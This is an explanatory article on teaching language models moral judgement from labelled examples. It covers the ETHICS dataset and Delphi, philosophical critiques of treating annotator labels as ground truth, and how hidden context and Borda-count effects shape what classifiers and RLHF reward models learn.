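# Learning ethical judgement from labelled examples when the right answer depends on context

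## How is a model taught to judge right and wrong from labelled examples?

Learning ethical judgement from labelled examples is a technique in machine learning, where a program learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers collect short descriptions of conduct, such as "ignoring a phone call from my boss". People called annotators give each description an answer, or label, such as "bad". The program then adjusts itself until it reproduces those labels, and its makers hope that it will also answer sensibly about conduct that was not in the examples. Most labels in this field are verdicts, meaning short moral judgements given without reasons.

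Older work on machine ethics mostly started from principles. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to start from cases instead. First, principles conflict in ordinary life. Someone who lies to spare a relative's feelings breaks a rule against lying in order to keep a rule against hurting people, and a machine given both rules would still have to weigh them. Second, people disagree about which principles are right, so a scientist who programmed some in would be imposing a personal choice on everyone else. The philosopher John Rawls sketched the alternative in a 1951 thought experiment, in which many people's judgements on many cases are gathered and searched for a shared pattern. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must sometimes overrule common beliefs. Jiang and colleagues accept this, because a program that learns only from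 people's judgements will also learn their prejudices.

### Training on labels

The general method is called supervised learning. Each description x has a label y, which for simplicity we assume is either "wrong" or "not wrong". The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in x and gives each possible label a probability, and these add up to 1. Before training, these probabilities are little better than guesses.

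Training needs a measure of how bad a guess was, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the label the annotator chose. If an annotator marked ignoring the boss's call as "wrong" and the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.9, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the average loss over a small batch of examples, then repeats this with the next batch.

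The formula uses only the input x and the label y, so it leaves out anything else the annotator knew or pictured. The label counts as the correct answer even if the annotator misread the question.

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it can judge new ones. Researchers hold some examples back as a test set and report accuracy, the share of these unseen cases on which the model's most likely answer matches the label. The test labels normally come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels, so high accuracy means that the model predicts those annotators' judgements well.

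The examples are written in ordinary language, so a model must be able to process that language before it can learn to judge conduct. Researchers therefore start with a language model, which has already been trained on an enormous body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. This stage needs no annotators because the text itself contains the right answers. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here the moral ones. The model can learn in the first stage that kicks hurt dogs and that bosses tend to ring about work, and fine-tuning teaches it to connect such facts to verdicts. Few-shot prompting avoids the computation of further training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The researcher puts a few dozen solved examples before the new question and lets the model continue the pattern.

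Some judgements come more easily as comparisons. Few people could say how pleasant an afternoon was on a scale of 1 to 100, but most could say which of two afternoons was better. For training on pairwise comparisons, the model gives each situation s a single score U(s), and the loss for a pair in which annotators preferred s₁ to s₂ is

loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a number from 0 to 1, which is treated as the probability that the first situation is the better one. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred situation scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Adding ten to every score would leave every loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores. The scores therefore rank situations without showing which are acceptable, and the better of two bad acts still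 gets the higher score. Developers of chat assistants use the same kind of loss when they train on people's choices between two replies.

### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large test of the method on moral questions. Its ETHICS dataset has over 130,000 examples in five parts. Four follow traditions in moral philosophy, and the fifth collects everyday intuitions.

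| Part | What the model has to decide | Size | Agreement needed to keep an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | about 27,000 | 4 of 5 annotators |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty that comes with a role, is reasonable | about 25,000 | 4 of 5 annotators |
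| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits the person in a scenario | almost 40,000 | all 3 annotators |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | about 23,000 pairs | a majority of 7 annotators, on every neighbouring pair in a ranked set |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done the act | about 21,000 | 4 of 5 annotators for short scenarios, 95% of votes for long ones |

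The deontology part has examples of a fairly typical difficulty. In one, someone asks a friend to walk the dog, and the friend can reasonably refuse because the dog was walked half an hour ago, but not because the neighbours don't walk theirs. The utilitarianism part applies the pairwise loss above to pairs of scenarios, such as a first date during which your mother insists on text messages and one where she insists on coming along.

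Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios. For several parts, they wrote near-identical versions with different labels, so that a model could not succeed just by spotting alarming words. Other workers then labelled each example again, and the researchers discarded any that fell short of the agreement levels in the table. The long commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed posts that were highly political or sexual.

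Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately set out to test uncontroversial moral knowledge, so a disputed item would be a flaw in the test. They also openly assume that the text of a scenario contains everything essential to the answer. "I broke into a building" is therefore labelled "wrong", although a firefighter might do it to save somebody's life. The annotators and the model are both supposed to assume the usual circumstances.

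After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large, a strong language model for its time, scored 90.4% on the commonsense part's ordinary test set but only 63.4% on a harder one. The researchers built the harder set by repeatedly training two small models on the data and selecting the examples those models got most wrong. They reasoned that easy examples often contain accidental clues in their wording. Some of the drop results from this selection procedure. BERT-base fell from 86.5% on the ordinary test to 48.7% on the hard one, slightly worse than random guessing, and one of the two models used for filtering was a compressed relative of BERT. Even so, RoBERTa-large's 27-point drop suggests that its ordinary score depended a good deal on wording.

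Individual cases point the same way. BERT-base put the probability of clear wrongdoing at 37% when a narrator "advised" a woman to have herself sterilised for the sake of the gene pool, and at 63% when the narrator "commanded" it. That difference could be defended. But changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth, which has no moral relevance, lowered the probability from 55% to 46% and reversed the verdict.

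Hendrycks and colleagues also kept about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split roughly evenly, and checked whether the models were less certain about those. The difference was small. Given one contested post and one clear one, the models' uncertainty identified the contested post between 53% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To check for cultural differences, the researchers had ten workers in India label each short commonsense test example, and the majority matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. The researchers attributed many of the mismatches to idioms and misunderstandings. That is plausible, but the examples had already been filtered for agreement among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so they were less likely to reveal moral differences between countries.

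*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, still uses this method. It has the same five categories and also leaves out examples on which evaluations disagreed.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

ETHICS was designed mainly to measure a model's moral knowledge. The ETHICS paper describes the training portion as too small to teach that knowledge to a model that lacks it. Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi to try to teach moral judgement on a much larger scale, and they opened it to the public as a website where anyone could type in a situation. Visitors sent over four million queries, and critics soon questioned whether a machine should give moral verdicts at all.

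The training material was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that Jiang and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. About 87% of it comes from Social Chemistry, in which crowd workers read a one-sentence situation, drawn from sources such as advice columns and Reddit confessions, and wrote rules of thumb about it, for example that it is rude to run the blender at five in the morning. The rest comes from the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, Moral Stories (brief narratives in which a character keeps or breaks a norm), the Social Bias Inference Corpus (online posts labelled for offensiveness), and pairs of actions from the Scruples corpus.

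The figure of 1.7 million is several times the number of occasions on which a person considered a case and judged it. Many of the items repeat a judgement in another form, which is sensible engineering. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb, and Jiang and colleagues turned each item into several by presenting the action alone and with its situation, each as a statement and as a question. They also varied grammar and punctuation so that Delphi could handle "ate pizza" after being trained on "eating pizza". ETHICS supplied some 10,000 short scenarios, which became 20,948 items.

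Delphi took input in three formats. In the free-form format, the user described an action or asked about one, and the model output one of three classes (good, bad, or "discretionary", meaning up to the person) plus a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, the input was a moral claim, such as that it is wrong to turn down trips one doesn't want to go on, and the model output agreement or disagreement. In the relative format, the model received two actions and selected the more acceptable one. Delphi was fine-tuned from Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already been trained further on commonsense questions.

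The 2021 preprint compares Delphi with GPT-3, then OpenAI's strongest language model, on held-out examples. GPT-3 had thirty solved examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Format | Items in the bank | Delphi | GPT-3 | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 1,164,810 | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
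| Free-form, "good" and "discretionary" merged | the same items | 94.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no | 477,514 | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Relative | 28,296 | 77.8% | 52.6% | 51.8% |

Delphi's combined score on a separate test set was 93.9%. A later revision of the preprint gives 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

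The difficulty varies more than a single figure above 90% suggests. Delphi could distinguish bad conduct from everything else fairly easily, but had more trouble separating good conduct from merely permitted conduct. The researchers had some justification for merging those two categories, since it hardly matters whether eating an apple is "good" or "discretionary". The 98% on yes/no questions probably overstates the model's ability, because a program generated the false claims by reversing the judgement in true ones ("it is kind" became "it is rude"), and reversed platitudes are easy to spot. Delphi scored lowest on relative questions, which require weighing one action against another.

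Jiang and colleagues also collected 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from crowd workers and the demonstration's logs. Delphi's two-class accuracy on these questions was 84.3%, and GPT-3's was 55.6%. The comparison somewhat favours Delphi because the answer key began as Delphi's own answers. Crowd workers approved most of them, and the researchers corrected the rest.

None of these scores directly measures whether Delphi's verdict changes with the circumstances, but Jiang and colleagues give examples. Delphi labels ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad. Adding "during workdays" doesn't change the verdict, and most people would think it shouldn't. If one is in a meeting, however, the verdict changes to justifiable. So the verdict doesn't change simply because a clause was added. But the researchers chose these examples themselves, and they also report failures, including one in which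 Delphi labels running a blender equally rude at three in the morning and three in the afternoon.

### Missing facts and real disagreement

The boss's phone call can cause trouble for a labelled example in two quite different ways.

The description may leave out a fact that decides the matter. One annotator reads "ignoring a phone call from my boss", pictures an idle afternoon at a desk, and answers "bad". Another pictures a meeting and answers "okay". They have no moral disagreement, and would probably give the same answer if both were told about the meeting. The Norm Bank has a version of this problem because of how it was built. The Social Chemistry workers wrote their rules after reading a whole situation, but many of the training items gave Delphi only the action, with the label unchanged.

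Annotators may also disagree when the description is complete. For example, two annotators may both know that an employee is meeting with a client, that the boss has called three times, and that about half of the boss's calls are about minor things. One thinks an employee owes the boss an answer by the third call, while the other thinks the client's time comes first. A longer description would not resolve their disagreement, because neither is missing any facts about the call.

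Five annotators might split three to two because they pictured different offices or because they disagreed about what employees owe, and we can't tell which from the count alone. The rule that Hendrycks and colleagues applied to short scenarios would discard the example either way. If a researcher instead keeps it and records the majority's answer, the model trains on "bad" whatever the reason for the split.

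## Does a label record the right answer, or only what someone judged?

A program can learn chess from the results of its games, because the rules determine who won. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, contrast such a program with one that copies grandmasters' moves and needs no information about the goal of the game. A model trained on moral labels also learns by copying. Researchers can't tell whether an act was wrong just by observing how it turns out, so they ask people and use their answers as targets. The training loss measures only how closely the model matches those answers, whether the people who gave them were wise or prejudiced.

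### How a description of opinion becomes a norm

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, made a detailed case against treating such answers as correct, with Delphi as their main example. Their central argument goes like this:

1. Training makes the model's probabilities match the labels. Suppose it succeeds completely, on new cases as well as old ones. The model then gives each answer roughly the share it would get in a poll of the people who supplied the labels.
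2. Those were particular people at a particular time, so the model can do no more than mimic them as they were then.
3. A verdict on a new case is nevertheless a prescription. To call an act wrong is to say how the world ought to be, whatever the speaker's reason for saying it.
4. A system built from a description of opinion therefore issues norms, and average opinion stands in for what is right without anyone having argued that it should.

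The first two steps follow from the mathematics. If anything, they overstate what a model learns, since a model trained only on majority labels doesn't learn the proportions a poll would give.

Talat and colleagues contrast averaging moral judgements with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that could be measured. Moral questions have no equivalent measurement, and the average answer tends to favour the status quo. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, so a model could learn it from labels collected there. Societies have dropped such views in the past because dissenters argued against them, but dissenters can't argue with a program that only returns verdicts.

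Talat and colleagues also object to the training material. Delphi's inputs are snippets such as "stealing money if you are bored", with no person or place specified. Some are ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Even a clear text may be a poor substitute for the situation. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

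Other items aren't about morality. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", and it gives the same answer, "you shouldn't", for Mormons drinking coffee and for pregnant women drinking coffee, which mixes a religious rule with medical advice. The annotators whom the source datasets describe are overwhelmingly white and American. A more careful dataset could correct such items and include a wider range of annotators, but its labels would still record opinions.

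### The replies from Delphi's researchers

Jiang and colleagues answered in a 2022 revision of their preprint that Delphi's outputs are claims like "people think abandoning babies is bad", rather than "abandoning babies is bad". They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose staff have asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and publish the most common answers by country without telling anyone how to live. Jiang and colleagues likewise reject using Delphi for human decisions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's public website had a disclaimer within days of its launch and, soon afterwards, terms that visitors had to accept.

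The comparison is fair for a reader who knows how Delphi works, but Delphi's output is just "it's rude", without the country, year and percentages that a survey table gives. People have also used Delphi inside other programs. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that it has steered software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game, and that they used it to pick the more morally positive sentences for computer-written stories. When a program chooses an action because Delphi rates it better, it is using a prediction about opinion as a rule of conduct. Talat and colleagues are right about those uses, and a disclaimer for human visitors doesn't affect them.

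The researchers became more careful about how they described Delphi's headline score. The 2022 version says that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time", while the 2025 article says, more accurately, that its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. However, the same sentence in the 2025 article still calls other models' matches "correct predictions". The article also says that releasing the Norm Bank doesn't imply endorsing its judgements.

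Talat and colleagues argue that conflicting judgements are fine in a description but useless as the basis for a norm, since a norm can't contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, because a finished moral theory has to be consistent but the judgements it starts from don't, and moral philosophers routinely start from intuitions that clash. This seems right, but Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't reconcile its conflicting inputs in the way those philosophers require, so its outputs are closer to the initial judgements than to a finished theory.

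The 2025 article defends including non-moral items by citing psychologists who deny a clear line between moral rules and social conventions. That argument can justify including an item about running a blender at five in the morning, but hardly one about a soy allergy. The article also acknowledges, without offering a defence, that most of the annotators were educated, white and American.

Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these statements, and 0.2% when the wording was "should have the right". The researchers counted every such answer as bias, whatever the annotators might have thought. They then collected new labels for about 78,000 questions from the website, many of them about race and gender, and retrained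 the model, which reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%.

They openly describe the human-rights standard as prescriptive, and it is a sensible one. But anyone who corrects a model this way relies on an idea of the right answer that didn't come from the labels. Génova and colleagues find that this also happens earlier, since a researcher who would keep sadists out of the survey has applied a moral criterion before collecting any answers.

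### Does it matter who is speaking?

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) objects to separating a moral judgement from the person who makes it. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Most of us would find that shallow, though we wouldn't object to someone using an app to work out mortgage payments.

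Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, whereas Adam's decision and any remorse that follows are Adam's own. Other people can advise Adam, but the weight of their advice depends on how they have lived and what they have faced. A sentiment that is profound when one person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Because a dataset contains the words without the speaker, Sparrow holds that there is no body of ethical truths on which to train a machine. Talat and colleagues have a related worry that, although a crowdworker can answer for a single judgement, nobody in particular holds or answers for the verdict a model produces from thousands of such judgements.

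The argument is persuasive about Adam, but less so about labels. Sparrow insists that ethics is objective, in the sense that Adam can't make a choice right just by approving of it. In that case, a label on Adam's dilemma could be true even if he would be foolish to trust it without knowing who gave it. Many of the cases in these datasets are also far simpler than his. For example, a person needs no particular life history to see that one shouldn't kick a dog for fun.

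### Deciding only where ethicists agree

A more practical response is to keep the labels but restrict which cases they cover. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that machines should not make decisions on matters where ethicists currently disagree about what is right. They expect that machines could still make many decisions, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

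Developers tested their own system, which infers principles from cases with agreed answers, and the results give a rough idea of how much room there is for disagreement. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from the cases used to train the system.

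All five ethicists sided with the system on 17 of the 28 questions. Unanimous consensus therefore covered 61% of the cases, and a larger panel would probably have agreed on fewer. Counting a majority as consensus would cover all 28, but it would mean overruling the dissenters on the other 11. Most of the disagreement was over whether a health worker should press a patient who has refused treatment, which is the sort of question people might want help with.

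The restriction also requires a machine to recognise disputed cases, which training only on agreed cases doesn't teach. The ETHICS models, which learned from examples filtered for agreement, could barely tell contested Reddit posts from clear ones. Newer models have a related weakness. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared them with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgements where people largely agreed, but failed to capture the spread of opinion where people were divided.

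A machine can't always abstain. In the Andersons' driving example, the car either takes control from the driver or doesn't. If the car does nothing because ethicists disagree about the case, the driver stays in control, which is one of the two disputed answers.

A consensus can still be mistaken, and both Sparrow and Talat et al. give slavery as an example. Consulting ethicists instead of the public only partly guards against this, since Aristotle defended slavery. Jiang et al. suggest that someone who believes in moral truth could treat a crowd's judgements like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average is often better than a single guess. Whether this works depends on the kind of errors people make. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority view among five annotators will be right 68% of the time, and among 101 about 98% of the time.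 But if a common prejudice reduces each annotator's chance to 40%, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%. Asking more people, or requiring more agreement, therefore removes careless mistakes but makes shared ones look more certain.

### What could a label be correct about?

To say that a consensus is mistaken, we need some idea of what it is mistaken about. This is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Suppose that four out of five annotators label "reading my teenage daughter's diary" as "wrong". That label means quite different things under the main metaethical views.

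| View | What would make "wrong" the correct label | Can one annotator be mistaken? | Can nearly all of them be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Reading the diary is wrong, whatever anyone thinks | Yes | Yes |
| Relativism (about societies) | The standards of a particular society forbid it | Yes, by misjudging those standards | Hardly, if the standards are whatever most members accept and the annotators are typical members |
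| Constructivism | The right kind of reasoning would rule it out, for instance a search for principles that everyone affected could accept | Yes | Yes, if they haven't reasoned that way |
| Expressivism | No fact would, because "wrong" expresses disapproval and doesn't describe anything | On simple versions, only by misstating their own attitude; later versions allow moral mistakes | The same |

Moral realists think that a right answer exists and that labels are evidence of what it is. But researchers can't look up the right answer to check the annotators' labels against it.

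Relativism is the view most favourable to majority labels, but it implies that a label is incomplete unless we know whose standards it reflects. Delphi responds "it's normal" to eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, though many people there consider it unclean. A relativist can call this an error caused by applying American labels outside America. Some relativists tie moral truth to each individual's standards instead. On that view, all five annotators of the diary case may be right, so the majority label may overrule someone who made no mistake.

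Constructivists would treat the five answers as a starting point. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that people who doubt moral truth could see collected judgements as a first approximation to the source material of morality. The correct answer would come from further reasoning, which nobody asked the annotators to do.

Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard allow talk of moral truth and error, although expressivism seems at first to leave nothing for a label to be correct about. But they hold that calling someone's moral judgement mistaken is itself a moral judgement. On their view, a researcher who changes a label from "acceptable" to "wrong" is making a moral judgement of their own, and can't present the change as mere data cleaning.

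All four views allow that annotators can make mistakes, such as misreading the scenario, and none implies that an answer is correct just because most of five paid annotators chose it. Jiang and colleagues say they can sidestep the debate between realists and their opponents. They can if they only want to predict what people will say, but they would have to enter the debate to claim that the predicted answers are right.

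### Can there be a benchmark for ethics?

The same difficulty affects the tests used to compare models. A benchmark is a dataset together with a way of scoring answers, and the scoring needs a ground truth, or set of correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics can't have one. Ordinary benchmarks also contain mistakes, and they cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in some widely used datasets are wrong, but anyone can check whether a photograph shows a cat by looking at it. Scoring a model on ethics presupposes equally objective answers, and researchers tend to assume these exist without defending the assumption. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to speak of values, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

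They are especially critical of scoring models on moral dilemmas, as is *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by diverting it towards one person, and in the other, by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Philosophers use such cases to work out why an act that foreseeably kills someone might sometimes be permissible. Marking models against a stored answer for each case misses that purpose.

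"Impossible" is probably too strong. If realism is true, correct answers exist, and the difficulty is verifying them. People with very different metaethical views would accept the same answer key for plain cases, such as torturing a cat for fun, as a test of minimal competence. Anderson and Anderson reply to relativists similarly, pointing to the many particular cases on which ethicists agree, though a relativist could attribute that agreement to shared standards. The proposal to speak of values also leaves room for more modest benchmarks, which test whether a model's answers match the values of a named group. A good survey can settle that, and the 2025 description of Delphi's score is close to such a claim.

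Some recent papers propose tests that don't need an answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that shouldn't matter morally. Someone still has to decide which changes those are. Changing a first name is an easy case, but whether it matters that the victim is the narrator's brother is itself a moral question. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking structural conditions before anyone chooses what values a model should have. Tests like these can reveal that a model has no stable moral outlook, but a consistently bigoted model might well pass them.

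In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had language models label moral examples instead of human annotators, using an algorithm that favours labels that cohere with one another. Models fine-tuned on these labels did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that language models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. That may be so, but the benchmarks they used, including the Norm Bank and ETHICS, measure agreement with human labels. The models may have absorbed the same opinions from their pretraining text, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that those opinions are right.

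## What does a model learn when the deciding fact is missing from the example?

Some annotators who label "ignoring a phone call from my boss" picture a meeting that the text never mentions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's answers but is absent from the model's input. The definition is deliberately broad and covers facts that only the annotator knew, the instructions they were following, random slips of judgement, and the annotator's identity.

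Let x be the description and y the label, as before, and let z be the hidden context. Given enough examples and a flexible enough model, training with the cross-entropy loss leads to

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The right-hand side averages people's answers across contexts, weighting each context by how often the labels were based on it.

The derivation is short. Suppose a share q of annotators call x "acceptable" and the model gives that label a probability p. The average loss on x is

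−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for each label matches the share of annotators who chose it. Every label came from some context, so that share is the weighted average above.

Now put numbers on the phone call. Suppose 40% of annotators imagine a meeting. The probability that an annotator answers "acceptable" is 0.95 for those who imagine a meeting and 0.10 for everyone else. The model learns

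0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44

In the example, nearly all the annotators who pictured a meeting accept the act, and nearly all the others condemn it. Hardly anyone thinks the act is borderline, though a reader might take 0.44 to mean that.

If the researcher keeps only the majority label, the model learns even less. The most common answer is "wrong", so training pushes the probability of "acceptable" towards zero, and the answers of the 40% who pictured a meeting are lost. A bigger panel makes this outcome more certain, as it does with a shared prejudice. A test set with majority labels would also score the model's answer as fully correct. Soft labels, which record how many annotators chose each answer, would at least preserve the 44–56 split.

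### More data and different users

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to 0.44, not to 0.95 or 0.10. The measured share will typically miss 0.44 by about five percentage points with 100 annotators and about half a point with 10,000. A larger model doesn't help either, because the input is the same whichever setting the annotator had in mind. The lowest average loss any model can reach on this description is 0.686, only slightly below the 0.693 from always answering 50–50. If the input stated whether there was a meeting, the lowest possible loss would be 0.274.

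The weights p(z | x) also come from the annotators' imaginations, and the people who use the model may live differently. Suppose a company whose staff spend most of the day in meetings adopts it, and 80% of the employees who ask about ignoring the boss's call are in one. The right figure for them is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

The model still outputs 0.44, because nothing in the text has changed. Most annotators who knew these employees' circumstances would accept the act, so the model's verdict is wrong. The verdict should change once more than about 47% of users are in meetings. A held-out test set wouldn't reveal the problem if its labels came from the original annotators, who pictured a meeting only 40% of the time.

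New labels from people who know the company could correct the average to 0.78, but that number would still be wrong for each employee, because each one is either in a meeting or not.

### Missing fact or moral disagreement?

The same 0.44 could also arise if 44% of annotators think an employee may ignore the boss whatever the setting, and 56% think an employee may never do so. The formula is unchanged, but z now stands for the annotator's identity instead of the imagined setting.

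Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such a number reveals little about how annotators chose their answers. They study choices between two options, but their mathematics requires only two possible answers, so it also applies to "acceptable" and "wrong". In their model, each annotator has stable tendencies, may waver, and may sometimes have no view, in which case they pick either answer with equal probability. Anonymous labels then reveal only the average answer. By their bounds, a 44% share is possible whether 0% or as many as 88% of the answers were random picks made this way. With the same share, stable disagreement between annotators could be absent or close to the maximum possible.

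Researchers can narrow down the explanations of the 44% by putting the same question to the same person twice, offering a "can't say" option, or writing the suspected fact into the description. The table gives four simplified explanations and the results each would produce.

| Explanation | Annotators who contradict themselves when asked twice | Annotators who choose "can't say" | "Acceptable" when the text states a meeting | "Acceptable" when the text rules one out |
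|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator pictures one setting and sticks to it | 15% | 0% | 95% | 10% |
| 44% always accept the act and 56% never do | 0% | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Every annotator wavers, accepting it 44% of the time | 49% | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| 88% have no view and guess, and 12% think it wrong | 44% | 88% | 44% | 44% |

In every row, two different annotators contradict each other 49% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between this figure and the rate at which individuals contradict themselves measures stable disagreement. The gap is zero if annotators disagree only because each of them is inconsistent.

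However, they also point out that a stable difference may not be a difference in values, because annotators may read the task differently and stick to their readings. The 15% and 0% in the table are too close to be much use here, since people with settled moral views also make mistakes. Only the last two columns clearly separate a missing fact from a moral disagreement, and they do so only if the researcher guesses the right fact. Someone who added the time of day instead of the meeting might see the share stay at 44% and wrongly conclude that the annotators disagree about ethics. It would be sensible to ask a few of the annotators what they had pictured.

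The method needs many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated answers, with 512 ordinary labels per question plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to abstain. Most of the ETHICS examples described earlier had three to seven annotators each. Researchers could realistically collect this many labels only for a sample of their questions, and real annotators who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer.

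### Comparisons and the Borda count

Hidden context has a stranger effect when the labels are comparisons. Chat assistants commonly learn from comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a scoring model with the pairwise loss introduced earlier, then adjust the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training with this loss brings the model's predicted choices as close as possible to the proportions in the data. The match can be exact only if some set of scores would produce those proportions, and no such set may exist when the data mixes contexts.

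Suppose the boss calls during a client meeting, and the employee can let it ring (A), send a quick text (B), or walk out and answer (C). In 60% of cases the annotator assumes the call is routine and ranks the options A, B, C. In the other 40% they assume an emergency and rank them B, C, A. A then beats both B and C 60–40, while B always beats C. No set of scores fits all three results, because if B is far above C and A is only slightly above C, B has to be above A, yet A beats B.

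Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training resolves the conflict with a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda score is its average win rate against all the options, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Learned score (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: let it ring | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 0 |
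| B: send a text | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.633 | 0.31 |
| C: walk out and answer | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.300 | −1.24 |

B wins, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. The trained model predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% of them chose A. If the researcher removes C, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. So whether the model recommends silence or a text depends on C being included, even though nobody ranks C first.

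The slope of the loss explains this too. The loss is lowest when each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A actually wins 0.6 against each of its two rivals, a total of 1.2, but the model can match that total by predicting 0.42 against B and 0.78 against C. Because an option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, the scores must rank the options by their actual total wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the match between predicted and actual totals to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues' main contribution was to work out what it means for data with hidden context.

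The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data, and comparisons that cover every pair equally often. It also assumes that the model can give any option any score, though a small penalty on large scores doesn't affect the ranking.

### When the assumptions fail

Real datasets don't cover every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues generalize the theorem to a Borda score that weights each rival by how often it is compared. In the example, B scores higher than A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn. This matters for language models because they readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. A researcher who samples ten versions of "walk out and answer" would raise B's score relative to A's without learning anything new about what people value. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the similar point that learned scores depend on which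 pairs the dataset contains.

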